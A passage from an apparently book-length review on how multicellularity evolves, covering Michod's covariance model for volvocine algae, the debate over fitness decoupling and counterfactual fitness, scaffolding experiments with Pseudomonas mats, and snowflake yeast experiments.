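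Specialised cells arose even more often, at least four times and perhaps six. The species called *Volvox* sit on several separate branches and divide labour differently. Some have sterile swimmers alongside cells that both swim and reproduce, while others, including *V. carteri*, have sterile swimmers and cells specialised for reproduction. Lineages also lost features. In *Gonium*, a three-layered boundary surrounds each cell, but in *Eudorina*, *Pleodorina* and *Volvox* it surrounds the whole colony. Lindsey and colleagues infer that their common ancestor had a boundary around each cell, which the *Volvox* family lost.

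Sterile cells evolved four or more times in these algae, which makes the group more useful for testing a general explanation. A single origin could have been due to some accident of one lineage's history. Repeated origins in a group whose cells cannot swim and divide at the same time suggest that the conflict between the two tasks contributed.

### Michod's covariance model

Michod's model gives each cell two quantities. Its viability v is what it contributes to survival, for example by swimming, and its fecundity b is what it contributes to reproduction. A cell that puts more effort into one has less for the other. The group's viability V is the average of v over its cells, its fecundity B is the average of b, and its fitness is

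W = V × B

Michod averages v and b across the cells before multiplying them because the cells of a colony swim together before any of them reproduces, so a cell that contributes nothing to swimming still benefits from the swimming of the others. If each cell's survival depended only on its own swimming, it would be right to multiply v by b for each cell and then average the results, which gives the average cell fitness, w̄.

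The difference between the average of the products, w̄, and the product of the averages, V × B, is the covariance of v and b:

w̄ = V × B + Cov(v, b), so W = w̄ − Cov(v, b)

When cells specialise, those with high v have low b and the covariance is negative. Subtracting a negative number makes W larger than w̄, so the group does better than its average cell. Michod calls this the covariance effect. Two cells are enough to show it:

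| Two cells, each written as (v, b) | V | B | Average cell fitness | Covariance | Group fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Generalists: both (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Generalists: both (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |

Neither specialist could leave descendants on its own, since one never reproduces and the other doesn't survive, but together they have a fitness of 0.25. This is higher than the fitness of two generalists with survival and reproduction both at 0.4, and lower than that of two with both at 0.6. The covariance effect is the same in both comparisons, so it doesn't show whether specialising raises the group's fitness. A group of specialists is always fitter than its cells are on average, but it competes with other groups, and some of those may consist of good generalists.

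### The shape of the trade-off

The trade-off curve, which plots the highest v a cell can reach for each value of b, determines which generalists are possible. If the curve is a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the best generalist is at (0.5, 0.5), and a pair of them scores 0.25, the same as the specialists. A convex curve lies below that line and passes through a point such as (0.4, 0.4), so specialists score higher. A concave curve lies above it and passes through a point such as (0.6, 0.6), so generalists score higher.

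On a convex curve, a cell that takes up a second task even slightly loses much of its ability at the first. Michod's simulations used v = e^(−4b), on which a pure swimmer that raises b from 0 to 0.25 loses 63 per cent of its viability. Raising b from 0.75 to 1 reduces viability by only 0.03, because hardly any is left. It is therefore wasteful for every cell to do a bit of both.

The simulations started with 10,000 cells in groups of six, and reproductive effort varied at random among the cells. Each generation, Michod formed new groups by drawing cells from the old ones in proportion to the old groups' fitness. After 100 generations, each cell put all its effort into one task or the other. Cells that lived alone settled at b = 0.25 with a fitness of 0.092, about half the groups' fitness. When the curve was straight or concave, cells in groups ended up with the same intermediate effort as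 cells living alone.

Drawing cells at random makes specialisation harder, especially in small groups. If pairs form at random from equal numbers of the two specialists in the table, half will contain two of a kind and have a fitness of zero. The average fitness is 0.125, below the 0.16 for pairs of weak generalists. A real colony avoids this problem because its cells share the same genes and development assigns their roles. In *V. carteri*, unequal division in the embryo produces both kinds of cell every time.

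In the model, germ cells are altruists just as much as somatic cells are, because both give up the ability to live independently. On the convex curve, a cell at (0.4, 0.4) could survive alone, but a cell that only reproduces could not. The two types still differ in that only germ cells have descendants in the next colony.

Michod argues that the curve is concave for single-celled volvocines and becomes more convex as colonies grow, because reproduction places a greater burden on larger colonies. *Analysis of motility in multicellular Chlamydomonas reinhardtii evolved under predation* notes that large volvocine colonies always have both somatic and reproductive cells, while small ones typically have neither. Michod's argument would explain this pattern, but because it was designed to do so, the pattern is weak evidence for it.

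An experiment tests part of the argument more directly. *The evolution of convex trade-offs enables the transition towards multicellularity* describes ten lines of *Chlamydomonas* that lived with rotifers, tiny animals that eat them. Within 500 generations, the algae had evolved a heritable tendency to grow in groups, and the groups had a convex trade-off between survival and reproduction. Both are only preconditions for specialised cells, which selection on such groups should now favour if the model is right.

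The model also leaves out cheats. Michod assumes that cells within a group do not differ genetically, so no selection occurs among them. This is reasonable for small colonies that begin as a single cell, and it lets the model isolate the benefit of dividing labour. The model therefore explains how parts come to depend on one another, but it assumes there is no conflict among them.

### Can fitness move from cells to groups?

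As cells specialised in Michod's simulation, group fitness rose and average cell fitness fell almost to zero. Michod calls this a transfer of fitness. Other biologists speak of fitness decoupling, meaning that the two fitnesses stop rising and falling together. Some of them have treated decoupling as a sign that a transition is under way or complete.

The claim that the cells of *V. carteri* have zero fitness can't be literally true. A lineage of cells with zero fitness would die out, but these cells multiply as fast as their colonies do. Suppose a colony has 2,000 somatic and 16 reproductive cells, and each reproductive cell founds a colony of the same kind. The number of colonies grows 16-fold, from 1 to 16, and so does the number of cells, from 2,016 to 32,256. If only a quarter of the young colonies survive, both numbers grow fourfold.

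Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022) prove in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* that this holds for a large class of life cycles. They sort collectives by size and let those of each size grow, shrink, die or release single-celled offspring at any fixed rates. Under mild conditions, the proportions of collectives of each size eventually stabilize, and the number of collectives of every size is then multiplied by the same factor λ at each step. The collectives' fitness is their long-run growth rate, ln λ. The total number of cells is the number of collectives of each size times the number of cells they contain, summed over all sizes. Since every term in this sum is multiplied by λ at each step, so is the total, and the cells' fitness is also ln λ.

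For example, if 60 per cent of colonies have 8 cells and 40 per cent have 16, the average colony has 11.2 cells. As long as those percentages stay the same, there will be 11.2 times as many cells as colonies, so both numbers must grow at the same rate.

The two counts can still differ over a shorter period, as when a body grows large but leaves no offspring. But the cells of such a body die with it, so over several generations both counts are zero. A lasting difference would require collectives that grow without limit, which Bourrat and colleagues consider unrealistic for a transition.

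Reports of decoupling therefore come from counting different things at the two levels. Biologists can calculate the fitness of a cell in three ways:

| What they count | What they leave out | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Cells dividing within one collective | Births and deaths of collectives | Whether a mutant line, such as a cancer, will take over a body |
| Cells living alone | Everything that happens in groups | What the single-celled ancestor may have been like |
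| All cells over many generations of collectives | Nothing | The same growth rate as that of the collectives |

Only the last count covers the same events as the fitness of the collective. The researchers who reported decoupling in an experiment with *Pseudomonas* bacteria, for instance, measured the fitness of groups over a full life cycle but that of their cells over only part of one. Three of them, Katrin Hammerschmidt, Caroline Rose and Paul Rainey, are among those who now reject the decoupling interpretation.

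### The fitness a cell would have alone

Peter Godfrey-Smith had raised a similar objection in 2011 and Pierrick Bourrat in 2015, and Shelton and Michod replied to both. They accept that the actual fitness of cells equals that of the group in their own models of uniform colonies. They write that only counterfactual fitness falls to zero, meaning the fitness that a cell with the same traits would have if it lived alone. They say this was always the intended meaning, and acknowledge that an earlier paper of Michod's may have caused confusion by leaving out the word "would". The specialists in the two-cell example have zero fitness in this counterfactual sense.

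Counterfactual fitness also helps with cases like the sorted giraffes, in which the groups have no effect on their members. Shelton and Michod split the change in a trait differently from the Price equation. With w for actual fitness and Ω for counterfactual fitness, and uniform groups in which the trait passes unchanged to offspring, the change is

Δz̄ = Cov(w − Ω, z) / w̄ + Cov(Ω, z) / w̄

where w̄ now stands for the average of actual fitness across the population. The second term is the change that selection would produce if the groups made no difference. The first is the additional change due to living in groups. For the giraffes, w equals Ω, so the first term is zero and all the selection counts as ordinary selection on individuals.

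An example with algae illustrates both terms. Half of the colonies consist of cells with a trait that improves swimming in a group (z = 1), and the other half consist of cells without it (z = 0).

| | Offspring per cell if alone, Ω | Offspring per cell in a colony, w |
|---|---|---|
| With the trait | 4 | 6 |
| Without the trait | 6 | 4 |

In colonies, the trait's share rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If the cells lived alone, it would fall to 0.4. The first term is therefore +0.2 and the second is −0.1, which add up to the actual change of +0.1. The usual form of the Price equation would give +0.1 for selection between groups and zero for selection within them. It would not show that cells are becoming worse at living alone.

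Bourrat and colleagues agree that counterfactual fitness can be informative, but they object to the word "transfer". The fitness a cell would have had alone does not exist in the colony, so it can't move from one level to another. They also argue that a decline in counterfactual fitness does not cause anything. For example, yeast cells that grow in clusters evolve an elongated shape because it lets the clusters pack in more cells. Long cells do worse than round ones when they live alone, so counterfactual fitness falls. If long cells did better alone, counterfactual fitness would rise, but selection in clusters would still favour the same shape.

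Measuring counterfactual fitness is difficult too. Researchers could shake a culture to keep cells apart or engineer mutants that don't form groups, but they have no agreed method. The result also depends on the environment they assume. Umen notes that *V. carteri* embryos can complete their development after researchers remove them from the parent, even before they begin to divide. In a pond, however, a reproductive cell without flagella would probably sink.

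The two sides, then, hardly disagree on the mathematics. Bourrat and colleagues are right that "transfer" is misleading, because it suggests that cells lose something that the group receives. But Shelton and Michod identify a real change. Unlike a swimming cell of *Chlamydomonas*, a somatic cell of *V. carteri* can't found a population. This is the mutual dependence that West and colleagues require of a completed transition. Counterfactual fitness would express the degree of this dependence, if biologists could agree on how to measure it.

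### Breaking a trade-off

Bourrat and colleagues propose following traits and the trade-offs between them instead of comparing fitnesses. They divide a transition into three phases. In the first, cells begin to form groups. In the second, selection favours a different balance between traits, such as slower growth in return for a longer-lived group, but cells remain bound by the trade-off they inherited. In the third, rare mutations allow one trait to improve without the usual loss in the other.

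Their model of the later phases has two traits, survival and growth. Most mutations that raise one lower the other (the effects have a correlation of −0.9), but a few raise both. At first the population moves quickly along the old trade-off, because the common mutations are enough to improve the collectives. Counterfactual fitness falls during this stretch because the single-celled ancestor already had the balance that suited a cell living alone. Once the population reaches the best point on the trade-off for collectives, only the rare mutations can improve it further, and evolution slows. Collective fitness keeps rising throughout, but counterfactual fitness need not keep falling. A biologist who looked only for decoupling could therefore miss the later, more important changes.

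Cyanobacteria, for example, are bacteria that photosynthesise, and many can also fix nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas into ammonia. But photosynthesis produces oxygen, which disables the enzyme that fixes nitrogen. Some single-celled species photosynthesise by day and fix nitrogen at night. *Trichodesmium*, which grows in filaments, does both at the same time in different cells, though the cells look alike. *Anabaena* divides the labour further, with specialised cells that only fix nitrogen and exchange it for carbon compounds from their neighbours. In the measurements that Bourrat and colleagues compiled, *Anabaena* performs better at the two tasks together than *Trichodesmium*, and both depart from the trade-off seen in species without such a division of labour.

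The cyanobacteria evidence comes from comparing living species, so it can't show whether the phases occurred in the proposed order. Two of the *Pseudomonas* lineages also seem to have escaped a trade-off between the number of cells in a group and the group's persistence, and the researchers could compare those lineages with their ancestors. But breaking a trade-off doesn't prove that a transition has occurred. Bourrat and colleagues note that it also happens in the evolution of animal body plans, and they treat it as a marker of a transition only where groups have already formed and persisted. Like Michod, they leave cheats out of their model.

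Michod's model already contains a version of this idea. On the convex curve, no single cell can do better than 0.4 at both tasks, but a pair of specialists averages 0.5 at each. The pair's average is above the curve, even though each cell is still on it. Michod wrote that groups could "break through" the constraints on single cells. The constraint still applies to each *Volvox* cell, which cannot divide while it has flagella, but the colony can swim while its reproductive cells divide.

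## Pseudomonas bacteria selected as groups: life cycles imposed from outside

Michod's model of the volvocine algae starts with groups that already give rise to new groups. Selection among groups can improve how they reproduce, but it cannot begin until they reproduce in some way. Paul Rainey and his colleagues have used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that readily evolves to live in groups in the laboratory, to study how groups might first begin to reproduce.

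### A mat and its cheats

When *P. fluorescens* grows in a still vial of broth, the swimming cells use up the oxygen everywhere except near the surface. Mutants that overproduce cellulose then appear, and the cellulose glues daughter cells together after they divide. Their descendants form a mat across the surface, where oxygen is plentiful. Making the glue slows each cell's growth, but mat cells still spread because single cells can't stay at the surface.

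Further mutations inside the mat produce smooth cells, which make no glue. These are cheats, because they get the oxygen without helping to hold the mat together. As they multiply, the mat weakens and eventually sinks.

In 2010, Rainey and Benjamin Kerr proposed that the cheats could also be the mat's first means of reproduction. A mat of sticky cells cannot found another mat, but a smooth cell can swim away, and some of its descendants may mutate back into mat cells. The mat would then act as a simple body and the smooth cells as its germ line. If so, a successful mat needs to produce cheats at the right time, whereas most theories of multicellularity emphasise suppressing them.

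Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, compares these cheats with the transmissible cancers of dogs and Tasmanian devils. Those cancers also began as mutant cells inside a body and now spread from one animal to another. Unlike the cancers, which produce only more cancer, a smooth cell can give rise to a new mat.

### Two life cycles compared

Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues tested the proposal in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (2014). They started each mat from a single type of mat cell and let it grow for six days. If the mat was still intact, they spread a sample on agar plates, where mat cells and smooth cells form visibly different colonies, and moved only the smooth cells to a fresh vial. Three days later they looked for new mat cells and started the next mat from one colony of the most common type. A line of alternating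 mats and smooth cells died out if its mat collapsed or if either kind of cell failed to produce the other.

At first, each change from one kind of cell to the other required a new mutation. In a preliminary trial, all 120 lines had died out by the sixth generation, mostly because their mats had not produced enough smooth cells in time. For the main experiment, the researchers divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. Whenever a line died out, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor from the same population. About five of the eight lines died out in each generation, but every population still had living lines after ten.

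A second treatment of the same size differed only in that the researchers transferred mat cells after six days and discarded the cheats. They compare this to reproduction by fragmentation, in which a piece of the parent becomes the offspring.

The researchers then compared evolved lines with mats newly derived from the original strain. They measured a line's fitness by putting it through one full life cycle in competition with a marked strain and recording what share of the new mats it founded. They measured the fitness of its cells by counting all the cells in its mats after six days.

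| Cells transferred after six days | Fitness of lines | Cells per mat | Production of smooth cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth cells (cheats) | Rose | Fell | Earlier and more reliable |
| Mat cells | Rose | Rose | Later and less reliable |

When mat cells founded the new mats, better growth of individual cells was enough to explain the lines' improvement, but when cheats founded them, lines improved even though their mats contained fewer cells. Hammerschmidt and colleagues called this fitness decoupling. The term is disputed, but the result does not depend on it. Lines did better because each kind of cell became better at producing the other, and this ability evolved in opposite directions in the two treatments.

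In line 17, the most successful line, a mutation had damaged *mutS*, a gene that helps correct errors in newly copied DNA. Errors became more common throughout the genome, especially where the DNA letter G repeats. One such row, of seven Gs, is in *wspR*, a gene that turns on glue production. Because cells read genes three letters at a time, an eighth G garbles the rest of the gene and the cell becomes smooth. When a descendant loses the extra G, it can make glue again.

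Repairing *mutS* made line 17 much less reliable at changing between the two kinds of cell. But this switch evolved in only one of the 15 populations, so it cannot explain the improvement in the others.

### Mixing the germ cells

A third treatment shows how much these results depend on keeping the lines separate. In *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues (2020) pooled the smooth cells from all the surviving mats in a population and used the mixture to start all eight vials of the next phase. Each new mat still began with a single mat cell. This time group fitness did not clearly change, but the number of cells per mat increased.

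Part of the reason was that dense growth traded off against reliable switching between mat and smooth cells. Among 15 lines newly derived from the original strain, those with denser mat cells tended to be worse at switching (a correlation of −0.71). In the mixed vials, descendants of different mats competed to become the most common mat cells, since only those founded the next generation. Selection therefore favoured dense growth at the expense of reliable switching. In simulations without the trade-off, switching improved even when the smooth cells mixed, though less than when they stayed apart.

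Mixing also made the groups more alike. If one mat releases 1,000 smooth cells and the other seven release 10 each, 93 per cent of the mixture comes from that one mat, and all eight vials of the next phase start with nearly the same cells. The term for selection between groups in the Price equation then shrinks towards zero. Rose and colleagues did not measure this loss of variety directly, but the mats in the mixed treatment looked identical.

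The mats in both treatments grew from single cells, so high relatedness within a mat was not enough for selection to improve the group. Rose and colleagues suggest that competition between cells from different groups may also help explain why dictyostelid slime moulds have remained simple for millions of years.

Growth from a single cell may also have evolved for reasons other than reducing conflict. *Fragmentation modes and the evolution of life cycles* points out that a group that releases one cell at a time stays as large as possible, which helps if large groups survive or reproduce better. Gao, Traulsen and Pichugin (2019), in *Interacting cells driving the evolution of multicellular life cycles*, modelled groups with two types of cell and found that most kinds of interaction favoured either breaking up into single cells or splitting into two nearly equal halves. Rose and colleagues note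 that equal splitting is very rare in multicellular organisms, and argue that it passes on mixtures of competing cells. In Gao and colleagues' model, cells change type at random when they divide, so neither type can take over permanently. This may be why equal splitting does better in the model than in nature.

### Scaffolding

Black, Bourrat and Rainey (2019), in *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality*, developed a general account of how groups could start to reproduce. In scaffolding, outside conditions make groups vary, reproduce and resemble their parents before they can do so by themselves. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) applies the idea to people and AI, and illustrates it with bacterial mats attached to reeds in a pond. Gaps between the reeds keep the mats separate, so they can differ from one another. When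 a mat sinks, cells from another mat can colonise the empty reed, which amounts to reproduction. The new mat resembles the mat those cells came from because it descends from it.

The model replaces the reeds with patches of food. *Individuality Through Ecology* explains that cells grow on a patch until the food runs out and then die. Occasionally, some cells disperse to empty patches, and patches with more cells at that moment send out more colonists. Patches whose cells grow at different rates therefore leave different numbers of daughter patches, which inherit their founders' growth rate.

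A hypothetical example shows why slow growth can win. Each patch starts with one cell and has enough food for the population to reach 1,024, after which half the cells die each day. Fast cells double every day and slow ones every two days.

| Day of dispersal | Cells in a patch of fast growers | Cells in a patch of slow growers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 16 |
| 14 | 64 | 128 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,024 |

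Fast-growing cells run out of food on day 10. If dispersal happens on day 20, a patch of slow-growing cells has about a thousand times as many cells left to disperse as a patch of fast ones. But if one cell of each type lands on the same patch, 97 per cent of the cells will be fast ones when the food runs out, and the slow cells will starve with them. Selection therefore favours slow growth only when dispersal is infrequent and few cells start each patch. The timing of dispersal and the separation of the patches create this advantage, so the cells need no adaptation for group life.

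*Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* notes that a patch can be a physical place or an organism that hosts symbionts, so scaffolding could apply to partners of different kinds.

Rainey describes an experiment with two strains of *P. fluorescens* that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The researchers put mixtures of the two in 60 small wells. Every two days they kept half of the mixtures and started two new ones from each, using about 100 cells per new mixture. When they chose which mixtures to keep at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the mixtures closest to equal proportions, both strains persisted. As in the stochastic corrector model, selection between groups made up for unequal growth within them. Rainey expects that longer selection would lead the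 strains to interact in ways that keep the mixture stable, but this experiment does not show that.

### Selection for the ability to evolve

A mat lineage survives only if it keeps producing the right mutants, so selection between lineages can favour those more likely to produce them. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, studied this for three years in four populations of eight lineages. Each lineage had to alternate between mat cells and smooth cells, and a single colony of the required type founded each phase. As before, copies of randomly chosen survivors replaced lineages that failed.

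One population died out. Two evolved faulty DNA repair, which raised their mutation rates at least 300-fold. In the fourth, one gene, *pflu0185*, became extremely prone to mutation, but the mutation rate across the genome did not rise.

This gene encodes an enzyme that breaks down the chemical signal for making glue. Cells are smooth when the enzyme works and form mats when it does not. Cells occasionally make an extra copy of GGTGCCC, a seven-letter sequence near the start of the gene, by mistake. The seven extra letters garble the rest of the gene and disable the enzyme. Losing the extra copy restores the enzyme. Gaining two more copies also restores it, because 21 extra letters make exactly seven groups of three.

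Extra copies also make further errors more likely. The first extra copy raised the rate of such errors in the gene about 150-fold, and five extra copies raised it to more than 10,000 times that of the original strain. As lineages came to rely on this sequence, the share that died out at each change of type fell from 26 to 10 per cent.

Like other mutations, these occur regardless of what the cell needs, and they change the gene in both directions. But because the experiment kept alternating between the same two types, an easy reversal of the last change usually produced the type needed for the next phase.

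The gene's history explains how selection could favour something useful only later. In the lineage that took over, *pflu0185* had already acquired 24 mutations that alternately switched glue production on and off. Some of these made cells transcribe the gene more often, eventually by about 30 times, which also made copying errors in it more likely. Each mutation spread because it immediately produced the type of cell that the current phase required. Its effect on later mutations mattered only over the longer run, as some lineages survived and others died out.

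Barnett and colleagues also ran a more demanding test. They started 32 lineages with one extra copy of the sequence, made their populations 30 times smaller and gave them only 24 hours for each change. Most lineages made the first change by losing the extra copy, and all of these failed to make the next. The survivors descended from lineages that had gained copies instead. After ten changes, they had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16.

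Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, tested whether the switch in line 17 from the 2014 experiment would stay useful. They compared the line with a version whose *mutS* gene they had repaired. Each version grew for ten generations in 48 standard vials and 48 vials about twice as wide, which require a stronger mat. Across both versions, first-generation mats collapsed in 40 of the 96 wide vials but only 3 of the 96 standard ones.

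Lines with the switch died out much less often. Those without it did not improve overall in standard vials, and some of them probably spread by luck. In the wide vials, a mutation damaged another repair gene, *mutL*, in the second generation. All the lines that survived to the end descended from the line with this mutation. When the researchers reversed the mutation, most of the gain disappeared, so the mutation was one cause of the line's success.

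In standard vials, however, the performance of lines with the switch declined after the third generation. Doulcier and colleagues suggest that because few lines died out, there was little selection between lines, while selection among the cells within each line continued.

### Removing the scaffold

If a flood merged all the patches in the numerical example into one pool, fast growers would take over again. The advantages of group life can outlast the scaffold only if groups can hold their cells together, keep other groups' cells out and produce offspring reliably, as the patches did for them. Rose and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could give such traits time to evolve. They also propose that groups could avoid competition among their germ cells by keeping offspring inside until they are multicellular, as *Volvox carteri* does.

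The genetic switch in line 17 is a step in this direction, because it makes the life cycle less dependent on rare mutations. But it does not keep lines apart or carry cells to a new vial, and the researchers still moved the cells in all these experiments. The decline in standard vials suggests that the switch needs continued selection between lines to keep working well. The evolved mats also fail both parts of West and colleagues' test, since smooth cells can live on their own and still multiply at the mat's expense. The lines count as evolutionary individuals while the scaffold is in place, but they are not yet fitness-maximising units.

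### What the experimenters supplied

One could object that the researchers supplied what they were trying to explain. They decided when a mat reproduced, selected the cells that would found the next one, kept the lines separate and replaced those that died out.

Rainey answers that group reproduction has to come from outside at first. Explaining it by selection among groups would be circular, because such selection requires groups that already reproduce. On his account, the researchers do what the reeds and the pond do. They did not supply the genetic switches or decide how cells would become better at changing type.

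This answers the circularity objection but leaves open how often nature provides a suitable scaffold. Barnett and colleagues call their regime "contrived" and say that such strict selection on lineages is probably limited in nature. In *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Tuning of Proto-Developmental Life Cycles*, Libby and Rainey (2013) modelled such cycles and found that selection strongly favours rapid switching if mat cells and cheats each create conditions that favour the other. They acknowledge that it is unclear how common these cycles are.

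The experiment with mixed germ cells makes this problem harder. In a real pond, smooth cells from different mats would swim in the same water, much as they did in the treatment where group fitness failed to improve. Rose and colleagues reply that cells from different mats might rarely meet if nutrients were scarce or the cells lived in separate soil pores. Both scenarios are plausible, but neither has yet been documented as a way multicellular life began.

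Bacteria that cause disease provide better natural evidence for selection on the ability to mutate. They repeatedly pass through small founding populations and face immune systems that attack whatever they recognise. Many have repeated sequences, similar to the one in *pflu0185*, in genes that affect how they interact with their hosts.

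## Snowflake yeast: why some transitions do not reverse

Cells that have started to live and reproduce in groups may stop doing so, because group life is usually an advantage only under certain conditions. Libby, Conlin and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*, note that the mat-forming cells of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* are about 20 per cent less fit than smooth cells when they have no need to reach the surface. If the conditions that favour groups disappeared for long enough, single cells should take over and the adaptations for group life would be lost. Yet no animal or land plant is known to have reverted to free-living single cells.

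Biologists have studied this problem in snowflake yeast, whose clusters grow and break up into new clusters. Unlike the *Pseudomonas* mats, the yeast clusters do not need a researcher to choose the cells that start the next group.

### Clusters from a single mutation

In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity* (2012), Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues started with ten populations of baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, which normally lives as single cells. Each day they let the cultures stand for 45 minutes and moved only the lowest tenth of a millilitre to fresh medium. After the first week, they replaced the standing period with a ten-second spin in a centrifuge. Clumps sink faster than single cells, so they were more likely to survive. After 60 transfers, branching clusters that look like snowflakes dominated all ten populations.

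Under this regime, the clusters were 34 per cent fitter than single cells. Without settling, they seemed to be about 10 per cent less fit, although this comparison used five strains of each kind and was not quite statistically significant. *Multispecies interactions shape the transition to multicellularity* describes a later experiment in which six populations of the same species spent 19 days without settling selection and never produced clusters.

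A yeast cell reproduces by growing a bud, which normally separates from its mother. According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, snowflake clusters result from the loss of a single gene, *ACE2*, whose protein controls the activity of other genes. Without that protein, each new cell stays attached to its mother, and its own buds stay attached to it.

Forming a group is an easy step, at least for yeast. The dairy yeast *Kluyveromyces lactis*, which has evolved separately from baker's yeast for about 100 million years, evolved clusters in the same way. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* reports clusters in all ten populations by the tenth round of settling, though single cells persisted alongside them. *Genomic sequencing reveals convergent adaptation during experimental evolution in two budding yeast*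 reports that every lineage had mutations in *ACE2*.

When the yeast began to form clusters, the clusters could also reproduce. As a cluster grows, its cells crowd together and push against one another until a bond snaps and a branch breaks off. The branch is less than half the size of its parent and has to grow for some time before it can release branches of its own.

All the cells in a branch descend from the cell at its base. If a mutation arises in one cell, only that cell's descendants inherit it, and they all sit further out on the same branch. Eventually a break separates them from the rest, and the new cluster consists entirely of mutants. The shape of the cluster therefore keeps relatedness high without any adaptation against cheats, and it turns differences among cells into differences among clusters.

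To test whether selection could now improve the clusters, Ratcliff and colleagues split one population into nine. Before each transfer, three populations had 5 minutes to settle, three had 15 and three had 25. After 35 transfers, the 5-minute populations settled about 20 per cent faster than the others, and their clusters grew to more than twice the original size before reproducing. Only a cluster has a size at which it breaks apart to reproduce, so the trait that changed belongs to the group.

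Some cells in the clusters also die by apoptosis, a form of programmed cell death. The researchers argue that dead cells are weak points that let large clusters release more branches, and smaller ones, which grow faster. Of 17 branches that contained dead cells, 76 per cent had broken at a dead cell, against 6 per cent expected by chance. When the researchers used acetate to raise the share of dying cells from 0.2 to 2.7 per cent, the average branch shrank from 40 per cent of its parent's size to less than 30 per cent. This experiment is only suggestive, because acetate might have weakened the clusters in other ways. Even in the evolved strains, no more than 2 per cent of cells were dying.

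Snowflake yeast meets one of West and colleagues' two conditions for a completed transition. A cluster has little internal conflict, but the cells do not depend on the cluster. When Ratcliff and colleagues separated cells with an enzyme, each one grew into a new cluster. Rose and Hammerschmidt, in *What do we mean by multicellularity*, therefore class snowflake yeast as a multicellular individual and reserve the word "organism" for groups whose cells can no longer live on their own.

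### Staying together and coming together

Snowflake clusters are clonal groups, in which cells stay together after they divide. Yeast can also form aggregative groups, in which cells that have lived separately come together. Some strains flocculate, meaning they make sticky surface proteins that bind cells together whether or not the cells share a recent ancestor.

*Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* directly compares flocculating and snowflake yeast, using 40 populations that evolved under daily settling selection for 24 weeks. By the end, the flocculating yeast settled 12 times as fast as at the start, and the snowflake yeast only 1.3 times as fast. On this measure, coming together looks like the better basis for group adaptation.

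But fitness in this experiment depended on growth between transfers as well as settling speed. The flocculating yeast gained fitness almost entirely through faster cell growth, whereas snowflake yeast gained it mainly through better survival of its clusters. Relatedness can explain the difference. A mutation that improves a flocculating group helps every cell in it, while a mutation for faster division benefits only the mutant's own descendants. A snowflake cluster soon consists entirely of the mutant's descendants, so they get the full benefit of a mutation that improves the cluster.

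The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* shows how aggregation can undermine cooperation. When its cells gather, some die to form a stalk, which lifts the others up as spores. In 2011, Jennifer Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues reported in *Science* that cheats, mutants that got more than their share of spores, spread when the team kept relatedness low by mixing cells before each round of fruiting. Some of these cheats could no longer build a fruiting body by themselves. The researchers also let mutations accumulate with almost no selection, to find out how often such cheats arise. They concluded that the mutations are too rare to destroy cooperation if each fruiting body develops from a single clone.

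The same contrast appears across the tree of life. *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (Fisher, 2015) presents a 2013 comparative study by Fisher, Charlie Cornwallis and Stuart West. They found that obligate multicellularity, in which cells can live only as parts of a group, has evolved only where cells stay together after dividing. Aggregating species such as *Dictyostelium* have remained facultative, forming groups only some of the time.

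Fisher explains this with a version of Hamilton's rule that compares two kinds of offspring. A cell should help another cell reproduce if

r_h × B > r_o × C

where r_h is its relatedness to the offspring it could help to produce, r_o is its relatedness to its own offspring, and B and C have the same meaning as before. In a clone, r_h and r_o are equal and cancel out. A cell should then do whatever produces more offspring in total, no matter whose they are. In an aggregate with r_h at half of r_o, helping has to produce more than twice as many offspring as it costs.

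Some algae that form clonal groups are still facultative, so staying together does not guarantee a transition. The comparison also can't separate the effect of relatedness from the effect of a solitary stage. Aggregating cells have to feed and divide alone before they gather, so selection in every generation removes traits that would make them bad at living alone. Clonal groups can go without this stage, and their cells can lose the abilities it requires. Relatedness and the solitary stage probably both contribute, and the solitary stage would matter even if aggregates had no cheats.

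### Clusters visible to the naked eye

In 2018, Ratcliff's group started an experiment that they intend to run for decades. *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues, 2023) covers its first 600 daily transfers, or about 3,000 generations. This time the researchers deleted both copies of *ACE2* themselves, so that all 15 populations began with the same kind of cluster. Five populations could not use oxygen, five had to use it, and five could both use it and ferment sugar without it.

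All five populations that could not use oxygen evolved clusters visible to the naked eye:

| | At the start | After 600 transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Average radius of a cluster | 16 micrometres | 434 micrometres |
| Cells in a cluster | About 100 | About 450,000 |
| Length of a cell divided by its width | 1.2 | 2.7 |

These clusters had about 20,000 times the volume of their ancestors. When they competed with the ancestor under settling selection, they rose from about half of the population to 99.9 per cent in three days. The ten populations that could use oxygen stayed microscopic, and their clusters did not double in radius. Oxygen barely reaches the inside of a large cluster, which slows growth there in yeast that relies on oxygen but not in yeast that cannot use it.

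The clusters grew so large because their cells became longer. Long cells pack less tightly than round ones, which reduces the strain that breaks clusters apart. In the largest clusters, branches also grew around one another, so a cluster held together even after some of its bonds broke. In samples from one population, a single tangle contained 93 per cent of the separate pieces on average. Clusters that had been weaker than gelatin became as tough as wood. The original snowflake strain also formed large clusters when the researchers deleted three more of its genes that affect cell shape and bonds.

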